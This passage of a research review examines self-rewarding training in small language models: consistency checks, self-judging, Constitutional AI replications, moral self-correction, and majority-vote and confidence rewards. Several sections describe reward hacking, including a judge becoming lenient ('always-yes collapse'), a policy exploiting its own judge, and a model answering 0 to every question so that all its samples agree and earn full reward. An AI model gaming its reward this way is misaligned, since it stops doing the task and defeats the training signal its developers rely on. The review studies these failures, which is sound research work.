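*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to continue after a poor first round. It proves that a single round fails with a probability of at least the order of √(κ<sub>0</sub>/*n*), where *n* is the amount of data and κ<sub>0</sub> is larger for a worse starting model. Under the paper's assumptions, repeated rounds overcome a poor start because the early ones stabilise the model by rewarding the outputs it is most confident in. But Llama-2 lost about one point in the first round and eight more in the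 second, so the assumptions evidently do not hold for every weak model.

### Do consistency checks help?

CREAM reduces the influence of rankings that change from one round to the next. The current model and the previous round's model each rank five replies. If *C* is the share of reply pairs that both put in the same order, averaged over all requests, the training loss is

$$C \cdot L_{\text{original}} + (1-C) \cdot L_{\text{reversed}}$$

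where the second term is the DPO loss with the preferred and dispreferred replies swapped. When *C* is 1 this is ordinary DPO, and when *C* is 0.5 the model learns to prefer neither reply.

CREAM prevented most of the damage. Llama-3 stayed at 82.7% after five rounds, 14 points higher than with plain self-rewarding. But CREAM did not make Llama-2 a good judge, and Llama-2 gained only about one point, compared with ten with an outside judge that also had the correct answers.

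It is also unclear why CREAM works. In the first round *C* was only 0.39, so the loss slightly favored the reverse of the model's own rankings, yet Llama-3's accuracy rose by 1.5 points. That is hard to explain if the gain came from picking out reliable rankings.

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways for one model to judge pairs of replies, by written verdict and by the change in each reply's probability, as in CREAM. In Mistral-7B, the two methods disagreed on about half of all pairs, the rate expected by chance. On a standard test of judging, the written verdicts were right about 50% of the time, and about 60% in the instruction-tuned version.

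Three rounds of plain self-rewarding barely changed the instruction-tuned version's win rate on AlpacaEval after a correction for length, from 23.5% to 24.0%. The uncorrected win rate rose from 16% to 28%, but the replies also became almost twice as long, and GPT-4 tends to rate long replies higher.

Zhou and colleagues then trained the two judges to agree and used only the pairs on which they did. The basic Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, compared with 15.9% for training with an outside reward model. Other changes, such as averaging four judging prompts and penalising long replies, contributed to the rise. The gains did not extend to arithmetic, where accuracy on GSM8K stayed at about 36%.

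Neither method needs an answer key, so both are easy to use. But agreement is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

### When training changes the judge

In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, the model gave all its verdicts before each update, so the judge stayed the same within a round. But reinforcement learning updates the model continually, so if the judge shares the policy's weights, training can raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the judge more lenient.

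*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge became more lenient. The method splits a request into a checklist, such as "exactly three bullet points" and "mentions Paris", and the reward is the share of items that the judge marks as met. When one model both wrote and judged the responses without safeguards, its score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps, while the reward it gave itself rose. The researchers call this "always-yes collapse".

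They reduced the problem by also training the judge on labelled examples and penalising it for accepting items in answers that should fail. The labels bring back some of the outside supervision that self-judging was meant to replace.

A task that is easy to check may offer some protection. He et al. trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 5 and 9 can make 47 as 9 × 5 + 2. The model proposed an expression and then judged it "True" or "False".

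The researchers describe the reward ambiguously. They mention computing rewards with an exact scoring program, but they also call the model's own verdict the reward "used during training". The verdict was probably the training signal, because they report that the reward's accuracy fell around step 200, which could not have happened if an exact program had supplied it. The program probably measured progress and supplied the oracle's rewards.

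On that reading, the policy began to exploit its judge and then recovered. The reward's accuracy settled above 50%, and the share of truly correct answers kept rising. Both models did better with this reward than with a confidence reward.

Instruction tuning made the method less sensitive to the wording of the judging prompt. The 1.7B base model improved with only one of two prompts, the one that told it to reject anything that was not an arithmetic expression and not to look for its own solution. The instruction-tuned version improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%. He and colleagues conclude that following instructions is the key to judging one's own answers. That is plausible, but they compared only one pair of models, and the tuned model was also much better at Countdown from the start.

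### Reports of gains at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters

The Countdown result shows that a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters can learn from its own verdicts. Most of the other evidence for small models is less relevant to judging. Qi and colleagues cite three methods that improved models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters: R-Zero, EMPO and INTUITOR. R-Zero and EMPO reward answers that agree with the model's other answers, and INTUITOR rewards the model's confidence. None of these methods involves asking the model whether an answer is correct, so their results don't contradict the finding that the 1B Gemma model was a poor judge.

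Those gains may also depend on the model family. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports longer training runs with the same kinds of reward on several models. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was already specialised in mathematics, improved with a majority-vote reward, and it did so on both mathematics and science questions. Training with a confidence reward led to collapse in every setting.

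## Constitutional AI in small models

Constitutional AI trains a model to follow written principles by having it criticise and revise its own answers. Small models can learn to follow such principles, but a stronger model usually writes or grades part of their training data. The best-known failure occurred in a model with 8 billion parameters. It probably came from flawed training text, but the experiment did not test whether a larger model would have avoided it.

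### The original procedure

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with a model that had learned from human feedback only to be helpful, so it would assist with almost any request. The first stage had five steps:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke harm. When a user asks how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
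2. The researchers ask it to identify anything harmful in its answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. They ask it to rewrite the answer, and it now advises against hacking.
4. They repeat the critique and revision until they have four revisions, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time.
5. They fine-tune a pre-trained model on all the revisions, together with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

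In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model reads them as options A and B, along with a principle such as choosing the less harmful response. The probabilities it gives to A and B become the preference label. The researchers combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, all made by people. They trained a preference model on both sets and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

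Larger models were better at recognising harm. They more often picked the better answer in a set of 438 pairs, and reasoning before choosing helped them considerably. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on human labels.

Bai and colleagues, however, give no minimum model size. In their experiments, small models' revisions were less harmful when the models wrote a critique first than when they revised directly, but large models showed no noticeable difference. In Saunders and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the smallest models were exceptionally bad at using critiques to revise summaries. One likely reason for the difference is that most first answers to Bai and colleagues' provocative prompts were harmful, so revision had few good answers to make worse. The critiques didn't have to be accurate either, since the 52B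 model's revisions were generally less harmful than its original answers even though its critiques were often wrong or exaggerated.

### The replication with Llama 3 8B

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Xue Zhang (2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3 8B. Zhang fine-tuned the base model on instructions answered by GPT-4, then had it criticise and revise its own answers to harmful questions. The first stage of training used about 10,000 of the revised answers. In the second stage, the model wrote two answers to each question, GPT-4o chose the less harmful one, and Zhang trained the model on about 5,000 of these pairs with DPO.

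| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 71% | 42% |
| Helpfulness, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| Helpfulness, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| Helpfulness, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The first row is the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. The other rows are scores out of ten on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations.

The model became much safer but less helpful. Zhang suggests that it lost helpfulness because it declined some toxic questions, but MT-Bench consists of ordinary requests, and about four-fifths of the loss came in the second turn. The training data is a likelier cause. Zhang describes using only harmful questions, each with a single reply, while Bai and colleagues included ordinary requests in both stages of training.

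The final model also began to repeat itself at the end of some answers, inviting further questions and wishing the user a great day over and over. Zhang found repeated emojis in many of the revised answers from the first stage and concluded that the model had learned the repetition and applied it to whole sentences. This is plausible, but Zhang did not report how often the repetition occurred or retrain the model without the emojis. Zhang calls the problem model collapse, but the model trained on its own revisions only once, so it may have just copied a flaw in the data.

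### Is self-improvement an emergent property?

Zhang concludes that self-improvement is emergent, meaning that small models lack it and larger ones have it, but showing this would require training a larger model in the same way. Zhang's only comparison was with the published 52B model, which differed in its training data, its reinforcement-learning method and the worked examples in its prompts. The 52B model also picked up stock phrases when Bai and colleagues trained it for too long, answering most harmful prompts with lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

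GPT-4o supplied the preferences, so the experiment also did not test whether Llama could judge its own answers. Llama wrote the critiques and revisions, and safety still improved substantially.

Zhang suggested having another model clean the revisions but did not try it. A larger model might have written cleaner revisions, so size could still matter. But a short program can find repeated emojis, and if removing them from the revisions stopped the repetition, the 8B model would need a filter rather than more parameters. Even so, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) already cites the result as evidence that the method can cause collapse in smaller models generally.

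Zhang, in *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, later did the cleaning with GPT-4o-mini, which removed emojis, repeated sentences and unfinished fragments from the revisions, and then from the answer pairs before GPT-4o compared them. Zhang instructed GPT-4o-mini to keep every refusal as a refusal. Training ran smoothly, and the model came to favour the preferred answer in 68% of pairs. Zhang describes the result as free of collapse, but had not yet measured repetition, helpfulness or attack success in the finished model. Smooth training is weak evidence that the model avoided collapse, because it shows how the model scores existing text, not what it writes. Zhang also did no matching run on uncleaned data.

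### Missing the harm and failing to remove it

In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested critique and revision without training on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first suppressed each model's tendency to refuse by removing a single direction from its internal activity. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised its answers and rewrote them. The table also gives each model's accuracy on a separate test of everyday moral judgement, where guessing scores 50%.

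| Model | Moral test, original model | Moral test, refusals suppressed | Main failure when revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2% | 59.4% | Noticed harm but only added warnings |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56.8% | 56.2% | Some of both |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73.7% | 71.8% | Missed the harm |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.7% | 53.7% | Missed the harm |

The two Llama-based models improved most, and the DeepSeek version, which reasons before answering, removed all harmful content in several of the six categories. Gemma and Qwen improved little. Some critiques even suggested ways to improve the harmful answer.

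The models are too close in size for parameter count to explain these differences. Suppressing refusals evidently damaged Qwen, which afterwards almost always answered "no" when asked whether an action was wrong. It still scored 82% on multiple-choice questions about illegal activities, so it had kept much of the relevant knowledge. Damage is a less convincing explanation for Gemma's failure to notice the harm, because Gemma had the highest moral score of the four after the change.

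The two failures need different remedies. If the critique misses the harm, the revision has nothing to correct, and fine-tuning on that revision teaches the model to give harmful answers. Such a model needs a better critic, which could be a second model or the same model with a different prompt. A multiple-choice format might be enough for Qwen.

Llama-3.1 often identified the harm but kept the harmful content in its revision and added a warning, so a better critic would do little for it. It needs help with rewriting, such as examples of good refusals or a filter that discards revisions that are still harmful. Instructions alone may not be enough, because the prompt already told the model to refuse harmful requests. The modification that suppressed the model's refusals may also have caused this failure, so an unmodified Llama might do better.

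A sound revision can still make bad training data. *contextual constitutional ai*, an experiment with Mistral 7B, describes a case in which the critique and revision were productive, but the prompt and revised answer together still formed a harmful text. To avoid this, it proposes choosing principles that suit the prompt.

### Moral self-correction at 22 billion parameters and below

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) make the most specific claim about a minimum size. They tested models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters and concluded that moral self-correction emerges at 22 billion. In their experiments, a model self-corrects if it gives a less biased answer when instructed to. The models received this instruction before they answered, so they did not criticise or revise anything.

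Only one of the three tests clearly supports the threshold:

- **Stereotypes.** A typical question asks whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, when the text doesn't say. Models below 22 billion parameters showed almost no bias to begin with, so there was little to correct. In the 175B model, the instruction cut bias by 43%, or by 84% when the model also reasoned first.
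- **Pronouns.** The models filled in a pronoun for a worker such as a nurse. At every size, their choices partly followed the real share of women in each occupation, and the instruction weakened this link only in models with at least 22 billion parameters.
- **Law school admissions.** Models below 52 billion parameters treated Black and white applicants alike, with or without the instruction. The 52B model was about 15 points less likely to admit Black applicants without it and about 5 points more likely with it.

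The next model below 22 billion parameters had 13 billion, so even the pronoun test shows only that the change occurs somewhere between those two sizes in one family of models.

In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) put the threshold for moral self-correction at 3.8 billion parameters. They tested seven models on pronouns and stereotypes, and instructions helped every model of at least that size. A 1B model did worse with the instructions, and two smaller models could not give answers in the required format. The 3.8B model, Phi-3, did better on stereotypes than Llama-2 70B, and the researchers credit this largely to Phi-3's safety training.

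The new threshold is no better supported than the old one. Liu and colleagues tested no models between 1 and 3.8 billion parameters, and the three models that failed were base models, with no instruction tuning. The difference in results may therefore come from training as much as from size.

Both studies also measure instruction-following more than moral judgement. When Liu and colleagues asked for biased answers, Llama-2 7B and 70B became more biased on every task. Constitutional AI requires a different skill, finding harm in an answer the model has already written. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that models are not morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback when correcting themselves.

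### Successful training and the help it needed

Several groups have since trained models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on written principles. Most of them used a stronger model for part of the work.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) used the most help from other models. gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, first trained on documents by Claude Opus 4.6 describing five rules for it to follow. It then trained on answers it had written with the rules in its prompt, and finally on grades from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two of the rules were new preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, and the model almost always followed them after training. Its scores on science questions and instruction following fell after it trained on the documents but recovered almost completely by the end.

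Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, succeeded with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Their principles were about ten first-person statements describing a character, such as a humorous or a caring assistant. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote answers in character, and DPO taught the small model to prefer these to its own ordinary answers. The small model then trained on 12,000 texts it had generated, which were reflections on its character and conversations with itself. Its scores on common benchmarks barely changed despite this self-generated data. The conversations were much more varied than the reflections, and the researchers report that including them made model collapse less severe. This supports the view that data quality was a large part of Zhang's problem.

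Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to critique their own answers. They built on *Reflect* (2026), a method of critique and revision that requires no training and remained effective even in GPT-4.1-Nano, the smallest model in its family. GPT-4.1 wrote example critiques and revisions, and the models then trained with GRPO, receiving a reward when a judge preferred their revision to their draft. A model could have exploited this by writing bad drafts, so the judge also compared each draft with an answer from the original model.

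A language-model judge preferred the trained models' answers to those of the untrained models in 67% to 87% of comparisons on principles absent from the training data, even when the untrained models were also prompted to criticise and revise. Small models are therefore weak at critique partly because they lack practice, as is true of judging. The method also worked when the judge was the model's own starting version, although GPT-4.1 had apparently still written the first examples.

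*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) trained models without using a larger one. Its principles described an agent that prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 but still accepts clearly good gambles. A frozen copy of each model had these principles in its prompt, and the trained copy learned to give similar answers without them. Gemma models with 12 and 31 billion parameters nearly matched their prompted copies on a standard set of gambles, while Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion improved much less, so model family mattered more than size. This method may also suit small models better than the original procedure because the model only has to follow principles in its prompt, without critiquing its own answers.

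Training on principles does not guarantee that a model will follow all of them. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports an experiment that trained models on documents about a seven-clause charter, then on examples that involved only five of the clauses. The models followed those five as fully as the test could measure. On the other two, training on the charter documents raised compliance from 26% to 37% in a 27B Gemma model and from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and results were similarly weak at other sizes.

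## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Majority-vote and confidence rewards let a model learn from its own answers without judging them. Accuracy usually rises at first, but in long runs on many problems it tends to fall, sometimes almost to zero. A model's earlier training matters more than its size. In one comparison, a model with 8 billion parameters failed within 40 steps while one with 1.5 billion stayed stable.

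### Votes and confidence as rewards

In a majority vote, every sample that ends in the most common answer gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. This works only if a program can compare the answers, as it can with numbers. Confidence rewards need only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens as it writes.

He et al. compared majority voting with four confidence rewards. In the table, *T* is the number of tokens in the answer, π(*y<sub>t</sub>*) is the probability of the token the model chose at position *t*, and π<sub>t</sub> is the model's probability distribution over all possible tokens at that position. *H* is entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures the distance from *U*, the distribution that gives every token the same probability.

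| Reward | Formula | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | $\prod_t \pi(y_t)$ | An answer that is probable as a whole |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \pi(y_t)$ | Tokens that are probable on average |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ | Few plausible alternatives at each position |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \parallel \pi_t)$ | Distributions far from uniform |

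### When the majority is wrong

A majority vote acts as a judge that accepts the most common final answer and rejects all others. If that answer is right, the judge accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, so its *J* on the question is 1. If it is wrong, the judge rejects every right answer and accepts some wrong ones, so *J* is negative.

Suppose the eight bakery answers were four 31s, three 7s and one 12. The vote would accept four of the five wrong answers and none of the three right ones, which gives a *J* of −0.8.

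The result on each question therefore depends on whether the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model's wrong answers are scattered, the vote can have a *J* of 1 even when the model is right only 20% of the time. But if half of a model's answers share the same mistake, the vote has a *J* of about −0.9 even when the model is right 45% of the time.

### The sharpening theorem

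He and colleagues derive how majority voting changes the probability *p* of the most common answer. Their formula assumes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current policy. If training fully optimised the policy for one set of votes, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With β = 1, each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by *e*, about 2.72. An answer that starts at a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93, whether it is right or wrong. A real update makes only part of this change. The main experiments also left out the penalty, so the formula shows the direction of training better than its speed.

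The theorem states that *p* converges to 1 under two assumptions: the most common answer stays the same throughout training, and every update covers at least some fixed share of the distance to the full update. The final policy gives only the answer that was most common at the start, but keeps the different lines of reasoning that lead to it in their original proportions. Convergence is geometric. If every update were complete, each one would eventually multiply the remaining distance to 1 by *e*<sup>−1/β</sup>, or about 0.37 when β = 1. For most confidence rewards, a similar proof is only sketched, and self-certainty needs a separate analysis.

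They checked the theorem by training on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 sampled answers per step. The most common answer initially made up 7% to 15% of the samples. After 50 steps, it made up at least 98.5% on every problem.

This theorem does not explain why accuracy collapses. If the model settled on its original majority answer to every question, its accuracy would end at the level of its first majority vote, which is usually higher than the accuracy of a single answer. For accuracy to fall to zero, the majority answers have to change, and the theorem assumes they don't.

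### Early gains and later failure

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. For a while, training with majority voting worked as well as training with true answers, or better. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. These choices affected when accuracy fell, but it eventually fell in nearly every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

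The rewards failed in different ways:

- Majority voting and self-certainty declined gradually and did not collapse during the first pass.
- The probability reward led to very short answers, because each extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 10-token answer earns 0.90 and a 100-token answer earns 0.37.
- The two entropy rewards led to repetition. They average over tokens, so a model can raise its score by adding text that is easy to predict, and a phrase it has already repeated several times is very easy to predict.

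Self-certainty did worse in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, where it caused collapse in every setting tested. He et al. tuned the training settings separately for each reward, which may explain some of the difference.

To find out whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, they also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its initial answer. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

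Training on one problem could still correct the model's answer to another. The researchers picked six problems on which the highest-reward answer was usually wrong and trained the model on each separately. Its answers to two problems outside this set then changed from wrong to right. However, these were the same two problems that the model had learned to answer correctly when trained on them directly, so they were favourable test cases.

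### When every answer became 0

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* shows how a collapsing run can end. Qwen2.5-3B was trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward. Its accuracy rose for a time, then collapsed after 500 steps. At step 846, the model answered one question about preparing a sugar solution and another about the maximum speed of a wheel. Its working contained the right results, 68.4 grams and τ<sub>0</sub>/*k*, but its final answer to both was 0. All the samples agreed on that answer, so they earned the full reward.

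Mode collapse and reward hacking coincide here because a majority vote measures only agreement. The model can agree with itself on every question by always answering 0, which is easier than learning to solve each question reliably.

The habit is also hard to lose, because GRPO provides no training signal when all the samples in a group earn the same reward. The model's working suggests that it could still solve at least some of the questions, and that it went wrong in getting from the working to the final answer.

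### Fewer problems, less collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote, with 600 updates for each set. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and led to reward hacking with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems held in all three random draws. The 600 updates covered the smallest set 600 times and the largest only about once, so repetition did not cause the reward hacking.

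The researchers suggest that a small set teaches the model isolated facts without changing its general behaviour. This fits with the policy trained on 512 problems moving about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32. GRPO may also have limited the damage, because with only 32 problems the samples soon agreed on nearly every question, leaving little to learn from.

Training on small sets did no harm even when the votes were wrong. The researchers selected 32 problems on which a wrong answer had won more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps the vote was wrong on all of them, yet accuracy on two sets of competition problems improved. The improvement cannot have come from the answers the model was rewarded for. Qwen models have shown similar gains with random rewards, so the effect may not occur in other model families.

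Majority voting may therefore suit a model that has to adapt to a small set of questions. When the same model trained directly on 40 competition problems without their answers, it improved on those problems and on a different competition, and showed no sign of collapse.

### Earlier training matters more than size

He and colleagues also trained four models on DAPO-17k, using majority vote to assign rewards. They measured reward accuracy, the share of these rewards that match rewards based on the true answers.

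| Model | Parameters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | Failed by step 40 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 8 billion | Improved at first, then collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | Reward accuracy near zero by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | Reward accuracy above 80% throughout |

Parameter count does not explain these results. Both small models outlasted the 8B base model, and models of the same size had very different outcomes. In each family, the model already trained on worked answers did better than the base model. The distilled Qwen model had trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

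*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* tested the effect of earlier training more directly by keeping model size fixed. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not improve at mathematics under majority voting. The researchers then trained the base version of the same model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by solutions to 43,500 problems with full reasoning. This version improved the most under majority voting. The extra mathematical text did not help when the solutions left out the reasoning, and solutions with reasoning produced modest gains without the extra text.

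The researchers link success to faithfulness, meaning that a model's working supports its final answer. They used another language model to rate faithfulness. In mathematics, Llama reached high rewards quickly, but its working often did not justify its answers, which suggests that it was memorising them.

### Model Collapse Step

He et al. propose using collapse during majority-vote training to test a model's existing knowledge before developers pay for a full training run. The Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. A model whose confidence usually matches its correctness should reach that step later.

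For seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, the values were 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. The researchers chose settings that make models collapse quickly, and the ranking stayed fairly stable when they changed those settings. Models that lasted longer also gained more from training with true answers. The test predicted these gains at least as well as the usual method, which compares a model's success in one attempt with its success in 256. The researchers estimated that the test needed 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for full training runs.

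Seven models are too few to establish a general rule. Their values also form two clusters, so a difference between model families could account for much of the correlation. Calculating reward accuracy requires true answers, although He et al. say that the test needs none. A developer without true answers would have to look for another sign of collapse, such as the model giving the same final answer to unrelated questions.

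### Why wrong votes can still help

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that studying one question at a time is misleading, because each update combines many questions that all share the same weights. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own votes accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it.

The researchers compared the update from majority votes with the update that true answers would have produced from the same samples. They measured the cosine between the two updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. After a correction for the limited number of questions, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for all five models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

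Their explanation is that wrong votes on different questions push the weights in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. A hundred equal pushes in unrelated directions add up to only about ten times one push, compared with a hundred times if they all point the same way. The pushes from correct answers share a direction, so they dominate a large batch. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

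This cancellation fails if the errors follow a common rule, as the results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base show:

| Reward | Share of rewards that were wrong | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True rewards, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True rewards, some flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True rewards, more flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Self-certainty | not applicable | 0.90 |

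Flipping by length rejected the longest right answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones. In the fourth row, more than two-thirds of the rewards were correct, yet the update pointed slightly away from the true update. The cosine of 1.01 reflects sampling error, since a true cosine cannot exceed 1. Self-certainty falls short because it favours confident answers on every question.

Rewarding the majority answer still improved the model less than rewarding the true answer. After 20 steps on Qwen3-4B-Base, it had raised single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 for true answers. But the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% for true answers. Most of the gain from rewarding the majority answer was therefore sharpening, as He and colleagues would expect.

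Among the hardest problems in the test, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training, and 13 of these had a right one afterwards, about three times as many as chance differences between samples would produce. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions. A theory that treats each question separately cannot explain this.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* gives further evidence that wrong answers alone need not ruin training. The researchers replaced the true answers to some problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced, while Llama models did worse once 50% were replaced. These wrong answers stayed fixed during training, whereas majority votes change with the policy, so the policy can make agreement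 easier.

### How problems pull each other towards one answer

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for why large sets of problems are more dangerous. In a simplified model, each of *N* problems has two possible answers, and the policy's preference on problem *i* is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where *u<sub>i</sub>* belongs to that problem alone, *v* is shared by all of them, and λ sets how strongly the shared part affects each answer. In a language model, *v* could represent a preferred number or a preference for short answers.

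Training then becomes a race. Each *u<sub>i</sub>* receives only 1/*N* of the training signal, so the problems take longer to settle on their own answers when there are more of them. The shared part collects the signal from every problem. A small accidental bias in *v* grows at a rate that depends on λ but not on *N*, and if it grows large enough before the problems settle, it pulls them all to the same answer. This happens above a critical number of problems:

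$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

Here δ is the initial size of the bias, and *G* is smaller when the policy starts out more confident. Halving λ roughly quadruples the critical number.

In one set of simulations, the critical number was about 536. Above it, the reward climbed to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, no better than guessing. Ding chose the settings, so the number's closeness to the 512 problems of He and colleagues is not evidence for the theory. The sharp change that the theory produces between small and large sets is more important.

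The policy's starting confidence also affects whether it collapses. With three samples per problem, the shared bias grows only while the policy gives its preferred answers a probability below about 79%. In the simplified model, a policy that starts above this level on every problem never collapses, no matter how many problems it trains on. This fits He and colleagues' finding that base models, whose outputs are less certain, collapsed sooner than models with further training.

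Ding tested the cause in a small neural network that had to identify which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. No run collapsed when the network's design removed the shared direction, but nearly every run did when Ding added a strong shared direction back. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, at least in a small network.

Collapse was harder to predict. The theory predicted almost no risk of collapse for one network because it was so confident at the start, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. A bonus for keeping the two answers equally common stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on an arbitrary rule. Ding did not test any pre-trained language models.

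### How early the outcome is fixed

The theorem of He and colleagues assumes that the most common answer never changes. They checked this with 1,024 samples per question but normally trained with eight. If a model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45%, the less likely answer wins a vote of eight samples about 39% of the time, with ties broken at random, but wins a vote of 1,024 samples less than 0.1% of the time.

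Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied how such votes decide the outcome. They trained three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with ten lettered options. They counted a question as decided once one letter reached a probability of 95%. When they kept training on 1,792 decided questions, no other letter took the lead.

The luck of the first few votes often determined which letter won. In the simplest version of their theory, two answers start well ahead of the rest, with a gap ζ<sub>0</sub> between the logarithms of their probabilities. The runner-up then wins with probability

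$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx P\!\left(Y > \frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where *Y* is a standard normal random number, η is the step size and $\bar\sigma$ measures the noise of the votes. A smaller step size favours the leader, because more votes count before the outcome is fixed.

In a real network, updates to the other eight options also affect the two leaders and can make the runner-up the favourite. Training on other questions at the same time also affects the result. The initial leader won 83% of the time when the models trained on each question separately, but 68% when they trained on 64 questions together.

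Hwang and colleagues simulated these effects before training, using each model's starting probabilities and a measurement of how updates to one option change the others. The simulation predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. This could help developers with only a few known answers use them on questions that are still undecided. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leader was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so the results may not hold for long solutions.

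### Is collapse inevitable?

He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable once training goes beyond what the model already knows, and that better settings can only delay it. However, the distilled 1.5B model and the models trained on small datasets remained stable throughout their experiments, although they might have collapsed in longer runs.

Ding disagrees most directly. In the simplified model, collapse depends on the number of problems, how strongly they affect each other and how confident the policy is at the start, so some policies never collapse. But some confident networks collapsed anyway, so this is not yet a reliable guarantee for real models.

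Wilson and colleagues dispute He and colleagues' explanation, but their evidence does little to settle whether collapse is inevitable. Their runs lasted about 20 steps, while the longest run by He and colleagues lasted about 1,000. Even over nine early steps, the errors from majority voting were weakly correlated and added up slightly faster than independent errors would. Wilson and colleagues also expect trouble when a model revisits the same questions until its errors accumulate, yet 600 passes over 32 problems caused no collapse.

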